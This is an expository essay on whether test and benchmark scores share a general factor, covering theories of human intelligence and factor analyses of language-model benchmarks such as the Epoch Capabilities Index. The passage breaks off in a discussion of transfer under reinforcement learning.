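Process overlap theory, which Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed in 2016, explains the correlations between tests by the mental processes people use to solve them. Some processes serve only one domain, such as rotating shapes for spatial tests. Others, the executive processes, serve many domains, because nearly every problem requires people to keep a goal in mind, ignore distractions and drop an approach that isn't working. Tests correlate because they draw on some of the same executive processes, although no single process is necessary for every item.

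The theory differs from Thomson's in how the processes combine. In a simplified form, the probability that someone solves a verbal item is

P = 1/(1 + e^−(G − b)) × 1/(1 + e^−(V − d)),

where G is the person's strength in the executive processes the item uses, V is the strength in the verbal ones, and b and d are the difficulties of the two parts. Someone who is average in both has a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 on an item of average difficulty. Someone two standard deviations below average in G and two above in V does not break even, as would happen if the strengths were added. The probability is 0.12 × 0.88, or about 0.10. A large vocabulary is little use to someone who loses track of the question, and in this sense the executive processes are a bottleneck. Within a domain, by contrast, one process can make up for another.

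Conway and colleagues used a simulation to check that such a mind would produce g. They gave 1,000 simulated people 200 independent processes, 50 of them executive and 50 each for verbal, spatial and fluid reasoning tasks. Each item on a verbal or spatial test drew on about six executive processes and 14 from its own domain, while items on reasoning tests drew on 14 executive processes and six from their own domain. The scores fitted a standard model with a general factor above three broad abilities. Measures of three kinds of executive process each accounted for about 16 per cent of the variance in g.

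In this simulation, however, the claim that no process enters everything holds for items but not for whole tests. Every test had 100 items, and even on a verbal test each item had a 12 per cent chance of drawing on any given executive process. The chance that a whole test missed that process was 0.88¹⁰⁰, about three in a million. All nine tests therefore drew on all 50 executive processes, and the sum of those processes acted much like a common factor. An examiner can therefore use any long enough test with executive demands to draw on all the shared processes.

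### The 2021 test

If the theory is right, different executive processes should each explain a portion of g that the others do not. Troche, von Gugelberg and colleagues (2021), in *Do Executive Attentional Processes Uniquely or Commonly Explain Psychometric g and Correlations*, tested this prediction on data from 228 adults aged 18 to 30. Eighteen subtests measured reasoning, clerical speed and memory. In one reaction-time task, participants reported the direction of an arrow among distracting arrows, which requires selective attention. In another, they watched a stream of letters and responded only to an italic X, which requires sustained attention. In the third, they pressed the key for whichever of up to four boxes contained a plus sign, a measure of decision speed that requires little executive attention. Each task had three levels of difficulty, so the researchers could isolate the part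 of a person's reaction time that increased with difficulty.

All three measures were related to g, but what they had in common explained about 25 per cent of the variance in g, and none of them explained any beyond that. Holding the measures constant also had little effect on the correlations between pairs of the three abilities. Decision speed showed the same pattern as the two kinds of attention. Troche and colleagues found no support for the theory but thought it premature to reject it. Their caution is reasonable because all three tasks measured reaction times, which may partly explain why they correlated.

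Conway and colleagues' own reanalysis of three older studies, with 243, 234 and 945 participants, was not much more favorable to process overlap theory. Only one measure of executive function accounted for variance in g that the others did not. They attribute the difference between this result and their simulation largely to methodological problems in the older studies. So far there is good evidence that something like attention is related to g, but little evidence that several separate processes each contribute to it.

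### A cause or an index

According to both mutualism and process overlap theory, g does not cause test scores. Van der Maas and colleagues (2017) use two examples to distinguish reflective factors, which cause the scores, from formative factors, which only summarize them. If someone reads several mediocre thermometers in many places, factor analysis will extract one reflective factor, the temperature that caused the readings. An economic index is formative. It condenses many figures into one, but a company does not prosper because its index is high.

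Van der Maas, Kan and Borsboom (2014), in *Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously*, concluded that if mutualism is correct, searching for g in the brain or the genes is useless. An index can still be a good predictor, and according to the 2006 article, there is nothing wrong with using g this way. A high loading is also harder to interpret in a mutualism model, where it can mean that an ability helps many others or that many others help it.

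The distinction matters when an examiner swaps tests. Removing one thermometer only makes the estimate of the temperature less precise, but removing an ingredient from an index changes the quantity itself, because the index is defined by its ingredients. How much this matters depends on how the ingredients correlate. To imitate the broad abilities found in real batteries, Van der Maas and colleagues used 16 abilities in four groups, with couplings of 0.08 within a group and 0.02 between groups. With independent limits of equal variance, their equilibrium formula gives correlations of 0.25 within a group and 0.13 between groups. An index of three groups then correlates at 0.94 with an index of all four, but at only 0.40 with the total for the group it leaves out, even if the examiner measures every ability without error.

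### What a new task would correlate with

In Thomson's model, a task that uses only new bonds has no correlation with the old battery. Under mutualism, a new task can correlate with the battery, provided the old abilities helped people acquire the ability it requires. For example, an eleventh ability, with its own independent limit, can be added to the ten abilities with a coupling of 0.08, so that it receives help from them but gives none back. If it receives help at the same strength, it will eventually correlate at 0.67 with the total of the ten. At half that strength the correlation is 0.41, and without any coupling it is zero, however many tests the battery contains.

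Those are the correlations after growth has finished. In this model, a person's starting level in the new ability is unrelated to anything else, and the help from the older abilities shows only as the new one develops. An examiner who tries out a new kind of task too early could therefore conclude that it is unrelated to the battery, even though the two would correlate a few years later. For AI models, the corresponding question is whether training on one kind of task improves performance on others.

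Mutualism with even couplings therefore supports the indifference of the indicator as fully as Spearman's theory does, once abilities have had time to grow together. The formulas for batteries apply unchanged, and any large enough set of tests gives nearly the same ranking. If the couplings come in groups, the examiner can choose tests freely within each group but has to cover all the groups. The principle fails for an ability that grows in isolation.

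Under process overlap, a new task correlates with the battery to the extent that it draws on the shared bottleneck. The examiner can choose freely among tasks that do so, but a battery of such tasks is a poor measure of performance that depends mostly on processes from a single domain. How much the bottleneck limits performance also depends on who takes the test. A person one standard deviation below average in executive strength has a 0.27 chance of passing the executive part of an average item, compared with 0.50 for a person of average strength. At three and four standard deviations above average, the chances are 0.95 and 0.98. The bottleneck hardly restricts very able people, so the same tests should correlate less among them. Some studies of human intelligence have found this pattern, but others have not.

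Practice should change the load as well. People need short-term memory while they learn a skill, but may no longer need it once the skill is automatic. If other executive processes work the same way, a task would correlate most strongly with the battery when the task is new, and less as people master it. Mutualism predicts that the correlation would start weak and grow stronger. Researchers could therefore learn something about which process dominates by giving people an unfamiliar task and an established battery, then testing them again after months of practice.

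## Positive correlations among language models

All the correlations discussed so far come from people. To apply the reply to AI, researchers have to establish premise 1 again for language models, treating each model as a test taker and each benchmark as a test. They have plenty of data, because developers publish benchmark scores for their models. Hugging Face, a website where people share models, also ran a leaderboard that tested thousands of models on the same benchmarks and accepted entries until March 2025.

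### The first factor analyses

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the Structure of Language Model Capabilities*, analysed 29 models on 27 tasks. The team included Hernández-Orallo and Andrew Conway, a psychologist who helped develop process overlap theory. They found three factors, which they identified as reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling, and concluded that language models' ability is not monolithic. However, the data covered barely more models than tasks, so they could hardly settle the number of factors. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, points out that the factor model fitted poorly and that its dominant factor, comprehension, rose strongly with model size.

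A larger study soon found something closer to Spearman's g. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) analysed the scores of 591 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard on 12 tests of school mathematics, everyday inference, reading comprehension and subjects such as law, medicine and marketing. All 66 correlations between the tests were positive, ranging from 0.35 to 0.99. The average was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for human tests. A general factor accounted for 66 per cent of the variance, while g usually accounts for 40 to 50 per cent in humans.

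Differences in test reliability explain some of the gap between models and people, but not most of it. Several of the benchmarks have hundreds or thousands of questions, and models don't get tired, so chance has little effect on their scores. Dividing an average correlation by the typical reliability of the tests estimates the correlation that perfectly reliable tests would give. The estimate is 0.75 for the models. For people, it is 0.51 to 0.57, using the reliability of 0.88 that the publisher reports for the Wechsler subtests.

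Ilić and Gignac had expected four narrower factors below the general one, in line with theories of human intelligence, but found only one narrower factor, which combined knowledge and reading. They called the general factor "artificial general ability" because they were not sure that it deserved to be called intelligence. Gignac had argued elsewhere that intelligence shows itself on novel tasks, and that language models may instead display achievement, meaning expertise acquired from their training material. Their article leaves this question open. If the models display achievement, the general factor may not extend to tasks that their training material did not prepare them for.

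### Larger samples and a confirmatory test

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, also found positive correlations when they analysed 156 models' scores on ten widely used benchmarks, using data from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. One factor accounted for 75 per cent of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76. By Spearman's arithmetic, the total score on ten tests that share this much variance would correlate with the factor at 0.98. Haznitrama and colleagues concluded that the benchmarks are largely redundant. A defender of the reply would welcome this redundancy, since it allows an evaluator to swap one benchmark for another.

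That analysis was exploratory, meaning that the researchers let the data suggest the factors. In a confirmatory analysis, researchers specify a structure in advance and test how well it reproduces the correlations. Ilić and Gignac began with a confirmatory analysis, but their planned structure did not work, and they settled on their final one after exploring the data. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) compared six possible structures, using answers from more than 4,000 models on the leaderboard to individual questions from six benchmarks. A structure with six unrelated abilities, one for each benchmark, reproduced the correlations worst. Hardy and colleagues preferred a structure with a general factor common to all the questions and a separate factor for each benchmark.

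They have stronger evidence for the general factor than for the separate factors. When they assigned questions to the six benchmarks at random, the more flexible structures still fitted well, so knowing which benchmark a question comes from helps only a little in determining what it measures besides the general factor. Every structure they tried also underestimated how strongly questions from different benchmarks correlate.

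Premise 1 therefore holds for the models and benchmarks researchers have examined, and more strongly than it does for people. But the models in these samples differ greatly in size and age, and either difference could produce high correlations by itself.

### Removing the effect of size

The leaderboard's models range in size from under a billion to more than 140 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers set during training. Kearns examined 4,395 of them on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult problems such as detecting sarcasm and keeping track of shuffled objects. Scores on different tasks had an average correlation of 0.64. The correlation was 0.93 for two tasks that both involve looking up items in a list, and 0.11 for the least similar pair, one about sports and the other about who is lying.

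Kearns then fitted an S-shaped curve to each task, predicting a model's score from the logarithm of its parameter count, and correlated the parts of the scores that the curves did not predict. The average correlation fell to 0.48, and some pairs of tasks became slightly negatively correlated. An average of 0.48 is still about what psychologists find among tests given to people. The drop would make little difference to an evaluator with a large battery. Two separate batteries of 19 tests would correlate at 0.97 if all the tests correlated at 0.64, and at 0.95 if they all correlated at 0.48.

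Kearns calls the general factor an illusion produced by scale, based on a comparison of factor models. In an ordinary model, the largest factor accounted for 72 per cent of the variance that the tasks share. In Kearns's preferred model, which includes parameter count and rescales the scores to follow an S-shaped curve, the two largest factors accounted for 41 and 36 per cent, so no single factor dominated. But when Kearns rescaled the scores without including parameter count, the two largest factors accounted for 41 and 37 per cent. The rescaling therefore seems to have split up the dominant factor, and parameter count seems to have contributed almost nothing. The models also allowed the factors to correlate, so several large factors could still share something general, as verbal and spatial ability do in people.

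Model size matters a great deal to the general factor. It accounted for 47 per cent of the variance in Kearns's dominant factor and about a quarter in Ilić and Gignac's. In the analysis by Hardy and colleagues, the general factor rose by 1.05 units for each tenfold increase in parameters. With the same increase, the separate factor for MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, rose by 0.52 units, while those for the other five benchmarks changed by 0.13 units or less in either direction.

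Whether an evaluator should remove the effect of size depends on which models they are choosing between. Someone picking a model to run on a particular laptop is comparing models of similar size, so they should use the lower correlation, which has the effect of size removed. But an advantage that comes from having more parameters still matters to someone choosing from all the models on the market.

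### Removing the effect of the release date

Among children aged five to fifteen, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because older children have bigger feet and know more words. Release date has a similar but more extreme effect on language models' benchmark scores. Newer models are better at nearly everything, so any two benchmarks will correlate in a sample that spans several years. If release date accounts for a share a of the variance in one benchmark and a share b in another, the two will correlate at √(ab) even if nothing else connects them.

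*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) measured the correlations between language models' scores on different benchmarks. The data cover 39 models released from 2019 to 2025 and 14 benchmarks, but 58 per cent of the scores are missing because developers stop reporting results on old benchmarks and early models were never tested on newer ones. Eight benchmarks had enough models in common to compare. All 28 pairwise correlations between them were positive, with an average of 0.82.

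The main analysis uses the 19 models with scores on all five benchmarks: MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), GSM8K (school arithmetic problems), MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval (short programming tasks) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science). Krakauer found that the first principal component, the weighted sum of standardized scores that captures as much of their variance as possible, accounted for 90 per cent of that variance.

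That percentage needs some translation, because a first component takes a large share of a small battery almost automatically. If K tests all correlate at r, the share is

(1 + (K − 1)r) / K.

The first principal component would explain 20 per cent of the variance in scores on five uncorrelated tests, and 5 per cent on twenty. If it explains 90 per cent on five tests, the average correlation between them is about 0.87.

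To adjust for date, Krakauer fitted a straight line for each benchmark to predict a model's score from its release date, then analysed how far each model scored above or below the line. Date accounted for 47 per cent of the variance on GSM8K and 72 per cent on GPQA Diamond. By the formula above, date alone would make these two benchmarks correlate at 0.58. After the adjustment they correlated at 0.47, the lowest of the ten pairs. The average correlation was 0.71, and the first component accounted for 77 per cent of the variance.

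So a model that scores higher than expected for its release date in one subject tends to do so in the others. This is the best available answer to the objection that the positive manifold among models merely reflects progress, but the estimates are imprecise. With only 19 models, a single correlation of 0.71 has a 95 per cent confidence interval from roughly 0.4 to 0.9. The adjustment for date may also be incomplete. Krakauer found that the best scores on MMLU, HumanEval and GPQA Diamond followed curves over time, and adjusting with a straight line leaves part of a curved trend in the scores, which can still produce correlations.

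HumanEval, which tests programming, and MMLU-Pro, which tests academic knowledge, correlated at only 0.04, even without any adjustment for date. This figure is based on a small number of models (some pairs of benchmarks had as few as five), but the result matters because people often use language models for both programming and academic knowledge. The average correlation among benchmarks can be high even when two of them are almost uncorrelated.

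Kearns controlled for model size but not release date. Krakauer controlled only for release date, and models released in the same month can differ a hundredfold in parameters, so some of Krakauer's 0.71 probably comes from size. None of the studies in this group reports the correlation among models of similar size and age, which would be the closest equivalent to testing people of the same age.

### A general component that seems to shrink

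The title of Krakauer's paper refers to a change over time. Krakauer divided the models into four periods and extracted the first component separately for each period, using only four of the benchmarks so that more models had complete scores.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 – February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 – March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
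| April – September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 onwards | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

On Krakauer's reading, the general component peaked when every laboratory was using the same approach of larger models and more data. It then declined as laboratories specialised, some in long chains of reasoning and others in programming or tool use. If this is right, it weakens the reply, because the indicators would become less interchangeable as models improve.

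The samples are far too small to show it. With three models, there are at most two components, so the first must account for at least half the variance whatever the scores are. With four models, a correlation of 0.43 has a confidence interval from −0.91 to 0.98. Even the two middle periods are hard to tell apart, because a correlation of 0.90 among eight models has an interval from 0.53 to 0.98, and one of 0.73 among seven models has an interval from −0.05 to 0.96. Krakauer accepts that the figures for the last period are only descriptive.

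When GPQA Diamond is included, the share falls from 92 to 77 per cent between the two middle periods, which have seven models each, and Krakauer puts more weight on this fall. The date-adjusted share for all 19 models is also 77 per cent, and Krakauer takes the match to mean that this figure describes the current state of the field. But the 19 models include those from the earlier period, so the pooled figure can't describe the latest models in particular, and the match may well be a coincidence.

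The other evidence of change is also weak. When Krakauer added models one at a time in order of release, adding DeepSeek V3 rotated the first component by 6.4 degrees, which the paper calls "The Great Rotation". This rotation changed the weights on the five benchmarks only slightly. Because the benchmarks correlate so highly, composites with the old and new weights would correlate above 0.99, as expected from Wilks's theorem. In the four-benchmark battery, the first component's share of the variance stayed above 90 per cent as models were added.

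### Negative correlations that arithmetic produces

Krakauer also looked for specialisation by removing the general component from the scores of the 19 models. Seven of the ten resulting correlations were negative, and the average was −0.24. Krakauer concludes that once general ability is set aside, getting better at one thing means getting worse at another.

Nearly all of that average is a product of the method. The five benchmarks have almost equal weights in the first component, so removing it is much like subtracting each model's own average from its five standardized scores. What remains must add up to about zero. A model with a remainder of +1 on one benchmark has to have remainders that total −1 on the other four. If K remainders have equal variances and always sum to zero, the variance of their sum is zero, which means that

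K + K(K − 1)r = 0, and so r = −1/(K − 1).

With five benchmarks, the average correlation has to be −0.25. Filling five columns with random numbers and subtracting each row's average gives the same result. The observed −0.24 is therefore weak evidence of a trade-off.

The individual correlations vary widely around that average and may contain some information. After the removal, MATH and GPQA Diamond correlated at 0.59 and GSM8K and HumanEval at 0.53, while GSM8K and GPQA Diamond correlated at −0.80. Krakauer reads this as one cluster for reasoning and another for routine execution. The date-adjusted scores, which do not have to sum to zero, show the same clusters. MATH and GPQA Diamond correlated at 0.86 and GSM8K and HumanEval at 0.90, and the correlations across the clusters were weaker but all positive. The clusters therefore look like those among verbal and spatial tests in people, where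 some pairs are more closely related than others, and not like skills that developers can gain only by sacrificing others.

Parallel analysis, a standard check, provides little evidence for a single factor over the clusters in Krakauer's data. It keeps a component only if it is larger than the ones that appear when a researcher shuffles the scores at random. No second component passed, but with these batteries one almost never could. The variances of the five components add up to 5, and the first takes 4.50, so the second can't exceed 0.50, while the threshold from the shuffled data was 1.48.

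Hardy and colleagues have more direct evidence of a trade-off, because they linked it to developers setting up models to follow instructions in a chat. These models scored 1.82 units higher on the factor specific to a test of instruction following and 1.03 units lower on the factor specific to a test of informal multi-step reasoning. The first effect was very stable across repeated analyses with different questions, but the second was much less stable. Hardy and colleagues present the trade-off only as a possibility.

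### Models that descend from one another

Factor analysis treats test takers as separate cases, but many entries on the Hugging Face leaderboard are variants of existing models. Contributors made them by fine-tuning a model (training it a little further), merging several models by combining their parameters, or compressing a model to run on cheaper hardware. Hardy and colleagues call the result pseudo-replication. It makes estimates look more precise than they are and biases them towards the model family with the most variants.

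The loss of precision could be large. Kearns counts 64 architectures on the leaderboard. With 4,395 independent models, a correlation of 0.64 would have a confidence interval from 0.62 to 0.66. If all models with the same architecture were exact copies, there would be only 64 cases, and the interval would run from 0.47 to 0.77. Fine-tuning does change a model, so the actual width is between these extremes, and the correlation is clearly positive in either case.

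It is harder to say whether shared ancestry also raises the correlations. Ilić and Gignac tried to find out by removing related models. They started with 3,862 models, used a clustering method to drop entries with nearly identical results, and removed those that had since disappeared from the site, which left 2,415. They then used names and parameter counts to cut the sample to 1,599. Finally, they applied a stricter rule, removing any model whose name was too similar to that of another model of the same size, which left 591. The results were much the same in all three samples, so the positive manifold does not seem to depend on near-copies. But names are a poor guide to ancestry, because two contributors can give unrelated names to models derived from the same parent.

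The Minnesota study of intelligence had a similar problem because most of its participants were twins, but the researchers knew who was related to whom. The relationships among language models are often undocumented, and even models that different companies train from scratch learn from overlapping internet text.

Relatedness matters more when an evaluator wants to find the very best model. Hardy and colleagues found that the contributor, which also stands for unrecorded differences in training, accounted for about 9 per cent of the variance in scores, more than the model's architecture did. They then ranked the models by a general factor estimated while allowing for contributor, size and type of training. This ranking correlated with the leaderboard's at 0.86, and about 90 per cent of the models in the top tenth stayed there, but only one model from the top 1 per cent stayed in that group.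 A general score can therefore separate strong models from weak ones quite well but still be a bad guide to which of the strongest is best.

### How narrow the batteries are

None of these batteries is diverse by the standards psychologists apply to human tests. Nine of the 12 tests Ilić and Gignac used come from one benchmark, MMLU, and the three composites of its knowledge questions correlate with one another at 0.98 or 0.99, so they are effectively one test counted three times. All 19 of Kearns's tasks are multiple-choice and come from BIG-Bench Hard. Ilić and Gignac acknowledge that they had no tests of spatial ability, short-term memory or speed, and that this probably inflated the general factor. Human verbal tests alone would be a fairer comparison. The verbal subtests of the Wechsler scales correlate at 0.55 to 0.60, which is below 0.73 but closer to it than the usual human average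 is.

Testing whether the general factor extends further requires a different kind of test. Haznitrama and colleagues adapted three from clinical psychology: completing a matrix of figures, searching boxes for hidden tokens without needlessly reopening any, and sorting cards by a rule that changes without warning. They gave these tests to ten models, some in text and some as images. The models' combined scores correlated at 0.86 with their averages on 11 standard benchmarks. This is good support for premise 2, although with ten models the confidence interval runs from 0.50 to 0.97.

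The picture version of the matrix test, by contrast, correlated with the benchmark average at only 0.09. Its scores were probably not just noise, because across six models they correlated at 0.87 with ARC-AGI-2, another set of abstract visual puzzles. With ten models at most, a correlation of 0.09 is weak evidence, compatible with a true value as high as 0.68. Matrix puzzles are among the better indicators of g in people, but if the low figure holds up in larger samples, the picture version could be nearly useless as an indicator for language models. Loadings depend on who takes the tests, so an evaluator has to measure them again on models instead of borrowing them from the human literature.

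### The Epoch Capabilities Index

While psychologists and statisticians discuss whether benchmarks are interchangeable, one widely used index already treats them that way. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives each model a single score based on whichever benchmarks it happens to have taken. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method. They assume that the score of model m on benchmark b is

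score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x).

C_m is the model's capability and D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, both on the same scale. When they are equal, the model scores 50 per cent. The slope α_b determines how quickly scores rise as capability passes the benchmark's difficulty. Ho and colleagues choose the values of C, D and α that bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones. Since the scale has no natural zero or unit, they fix the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, at 0 and its slope at 1.

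On this scale GPT-4 had a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5, at its high setting, 2.65. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, the equation predicts scores of 23 per cent for GPT-4 and 88 per cent for GPT-5. If the difficulty were 0, both would score above 99 per cent, and the benchmark could not separate them. An indicator must therefore have a difficulty near the capability of the models being compared, in addition to meeting Spearman's condition.

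Ho and colleagues fitted the equation to 179 models and 38 benchmarks, leaving out models with three or fewer scores. They had 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the 6,802 in a complete table. The equation can put two models on the same scale even if they took none of the same benchmarks, as long as other models link them. If model A took benchmarks 1 and 2 and model B took benchmarks 3 and 4, a third model that took all four shows how hard each benchmark is relative to the others. The index, which now draws on 41 benchmarks, can therefore follow progress over many years, even though individual benchmarks become too easy within a year or two.

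The method applies the indifference of the indicator and works only as far as that principle holds. Suppose a model has a capability of 2.6 in programming and 2.2 in understanding images. Its index could fall anywhere between these values, depending on which benchmarks its developer or Epoch AI chose to run. Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models gain about 0.55 units a year, so the choice of benchmarks could shift this model's score by the equivalent of almost nine months of progress. They say that a single number can't fully describe a model's capabilities, and that they chose one for simplicity, to see whether it would be informative.

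In tests by Ho and colleagues, the equation accounted for an average of 81 per cent of the variance for benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71 per cent for those with more than 25. They also compared the index with a measure from outside the battery, the time horizon, which reflects how long people need for the tasks that a model can complete. The index accounted for 85 per cent of the variance in the logarithm of the time horizon, while the median for single benchmarks was 62 per cent. A composite should do better than most of its parts if the specific factors cancel. However, some of the agreement must arise because both measures rise steadily with release date, which Ho and colleagues did not adjust for.

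They list several other limits. Most benchmarks are unrealistic and cover only part of the work people would pay for, and their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. Some benchmarks contain wrong answers, which limits the possible score. Results also depend on the prompt, the supporting software and how much computing a model may use. The method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, on which few models have done well so far. Because it uses each benchmark's average score instead of the answers to individual questions, splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence on the index. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* notes that coverage is also thinner for smaller models, because the organisation prioritises testing the most advanced ones.

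An index value is an abstract number, so Epoch AI also publishes a curve for each benchmark that converts it into an expected score. Models can depart from these curves in consistent ways. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests the ability to fix software, while several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench, and one, Gemini 2.0 Flash, did worse than predicted on the software test. Ho and colleagues consider this weak evidence that the two developers concentrate on different skills. They also cite a components analysis of nearly the same data, which found a similar contrast as a second dimension.

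## What makes language-model scores rise together

Premise 2 of the reply is that the correlation between tasks extends to tasks nobody has sampled. Correlations among existing benchmarks cannot show this alone, because whether it is true depends on what causes them. Psychologists have argued for over a century about what causes the correlations between people's test scores, partly because they cannot raise the same child again under different conditions. Developers can retrain a language model with something left out and see which abilities change.

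Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the text in a vast collection. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks such as mathematics problems and programming tasks, and the training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. Either stage could make scores on different benchmarks rise together.

### Four explanations

The simplest explanation is that one underlying ability grows as developers add parameters, data and computing power, much as Spearman thought one ability contributes to people's scores on every test. Scores on a new task should then correlate with scores on the old ones the first time models are tested on it. Training on a single benchmark would raise only the part of the score specific to that benchmark.

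Models may instead learn many separate skills, which benchmarks sample in the way that tests sample Thomson's bonds. Michaud, Liu and colleagues worked out an early version of this idea in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023). They supposed that a network either has a given skill or lacks it, and that networks learn the most frequently useful skills first. Suppose text calls for the k-th most useful skill with a frequency proportional to k^−(α+1), and a model has learned the first n skills. The model's remaining error comes from all the skills after the n-th, and is proportional to

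Σ k^−(α+1) over all k > n, which is roughly n^−α / α.

The error falls smoothly as n grows, even though a model learns each skill all at once. If α is 0.5, a model needs four times as many skills to halve its error.

In Thomson's theory, a person's strengths in different bonds are independent, but if all models learn these skills in the same order, a larger model has every skill of a smaller one and some more. The number n then acts as a common cause of all the scores, although the skills are unrelated. The order comes from the training text, so developers who mixed their text differently would get models with different skills, and the correlations would weaken. A new task would correlate with the battery only if it required skills that some models have and others lack.

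Scores may also rise together because training on one kind of task improves performance on others. This transfer is the language-model counterpart of mutualism. A new task would then correlate with the battery to the extent that training on the older tasks helps with it.

Finally, scores may rise together because developers work on every skill at once. Suppose that no skill helps with any other, that total effort varies across laboratories with a variance of 1, and that each laboratory's effort on a particular skill varies around its own total with a variance of 0.5. If scores reflect effort, any two skills will correlate at 1/(1 + 0.5) = 0.67. A task that no laboratory has worked on would have zero correlation with the others, and the correlation would rise to 0.67 once all the laboratories worked on it as they do on the other skills.

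| Explanation | Scores on a new kind of task | Effect of removing the training for one ability |
|---|---|---|
| One underlying ability | Correlate with the battery at once | That ability falls somewhat and the others stay the same |
| Separate skills | Correlate if the task uses skills that only some models have | Scores fall on every task that uses the missing skills |
| Transfer | Correlate if training on older tasks helps | That ability falls, and related abilities fall by less |
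| Work on everything at once | Do not correlate until developers work on the task | That ability collapses and the others stay the same |

More than one of these explanations could be true. For example, pretraining might produce something like a single ability, while developers use reinforcement learning to add skills one at a time.

### Claudiness

In an analysis for Epoch AI, Greg Burnham used the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index to examine the choice between the first and last rows of the table. Burnham kept benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, filled in each missing score using the five most similar models, and extracted principal components. The first component accounted for about half the variance. All its weights were positive, and those of the 12 most important benchmarks ranged only from 0.19 to 0.30.

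If the benchmarks had equal variances, a share of one half would imply an average correlation slightly under 0.5. That is about the human figure and well below the 0.73 that Ilić and Gignac found with their narrower battery. The true average may be lower still, because filling in missing scores from similar models tends to inflate the correlations.

The second component was only borderline significant in a comparison with random data. It gave positive weights to benchmarks in which a model operates a computer, does office work or plays the factory-building game Factorio, and negative weights to tests of vision and very hard mathematics. Burnham named the component "Claudiness" after a colleague looked at this mixture and said, "it's Claude". The five models with the highest scores on the component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI.

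The Claude models were weaker at mathematics than their general level would suggest, but not necessarily bad at it. A second component must be orthogonal to the first, meaning that the products of their weights on each benchmark sum to zero. Since the first component's weights were all positive, the second needed some negative ones.

Burnham describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and developers can only raise that ability. In the "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, which developers do because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, with one dominant component. The history of AI has examples of each. Early language models, trained only to predict web text, outperformed specialised programs on many language tasks, while AlphaGo played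 the board game go better than any human and could do nothing else.

Burnham regards Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on programming and other tasks in which a model acts on its own, and its models did not also become exceptional at advanced mathematics. The inference is reasonable, but a small second component is also compatible with a single underlying ability. Human test scores have verbal and spatial factors beneath g, and a theory of one ability can allow for similar factors among models.

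The amount of specialised training that developers do is stronger evidence. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the Chinese company Z.ai needed more training environments for its model GLM-5.3 than its developers could build, so it had AI agents build them. An environment is a simulated setting in which a model attempts tasks and receives a score. If practice on a few tasks improved everything equally, a company would have less reason to build so many environments. But Burnham acknowledges that it might still build thousands if practice transferred well and more variety made it transfer even better.

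Burnham suggests testing the models on an unusual benchmark that could not have leaked into their training data, and checking whether the scores correlate with the general component. But outsiders rarely know what a model saw in training, so they can't be sure what counts as unusual. Burnham also suspects that benchmarks attract more attention when the best models do badly on them. This bias would make the known benchmarks look less alike than tasks in general. The designers of human tests introduced the opposite bias by keeping the tests that correlated best.

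### Kimi without the cyberattack material

The Chinese company Moonshot has run something close to the experiment in the last column of the table. The Next Web reported in October 2026 (*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*) that the company had removed material about cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training to limit misuse. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. Its predecessor had scored 33 per cent.

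Removing the cyberattack material doubled the share of the test that the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. Yet the model still scored 48 points more than its predecessor. If each ability depended entirely on its own training, the removal should have eliminated most of that gain. Other training probably helped, because finding a flaw in a program requires understanding programs. The company's filter may also have missed some of the relevant material, since ordinary programming texts discuss security too.

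An evaluator cannot decide among the other three explanations using the hacking scores alone, and would also need both versions' scores on tests in other fields. If removing the material also lowered scores in programming and network administration but not in medicine, that would be evidence for shared skills or transfer. If it lowered only the hacking scores, that would strengthen the case for one underlying ability plus a part specific to hacking.

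The predecessor, Kimi K3, had the uneven profile one would expect if its developers had neglected one ability. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, it did well on general benchmarks but badly on tests of cyber exploits. One possible reason is that Moonshot trained it mostly on Claude's answers about general knowledge, programming and similar subjects. The US science adviser Michael Kratsios has accused Moonshot of copying a Claude model in this way. If that is the reason, K3's general score was a poor guide to its hacking ability because the answers it was trained on did not cover hacking.

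### Whether reinforcement learning transfers

Experiments with reinforcement learning can test transfer more directly, because researchers can train a model in one domain and test it in others. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from a Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) assembled 92,000 problems with checkable answers from six domains. Models easily got better at mathematics, programming and science when they trained on other domains. In logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables, they made meaningful gains only when they trained on the same domain.

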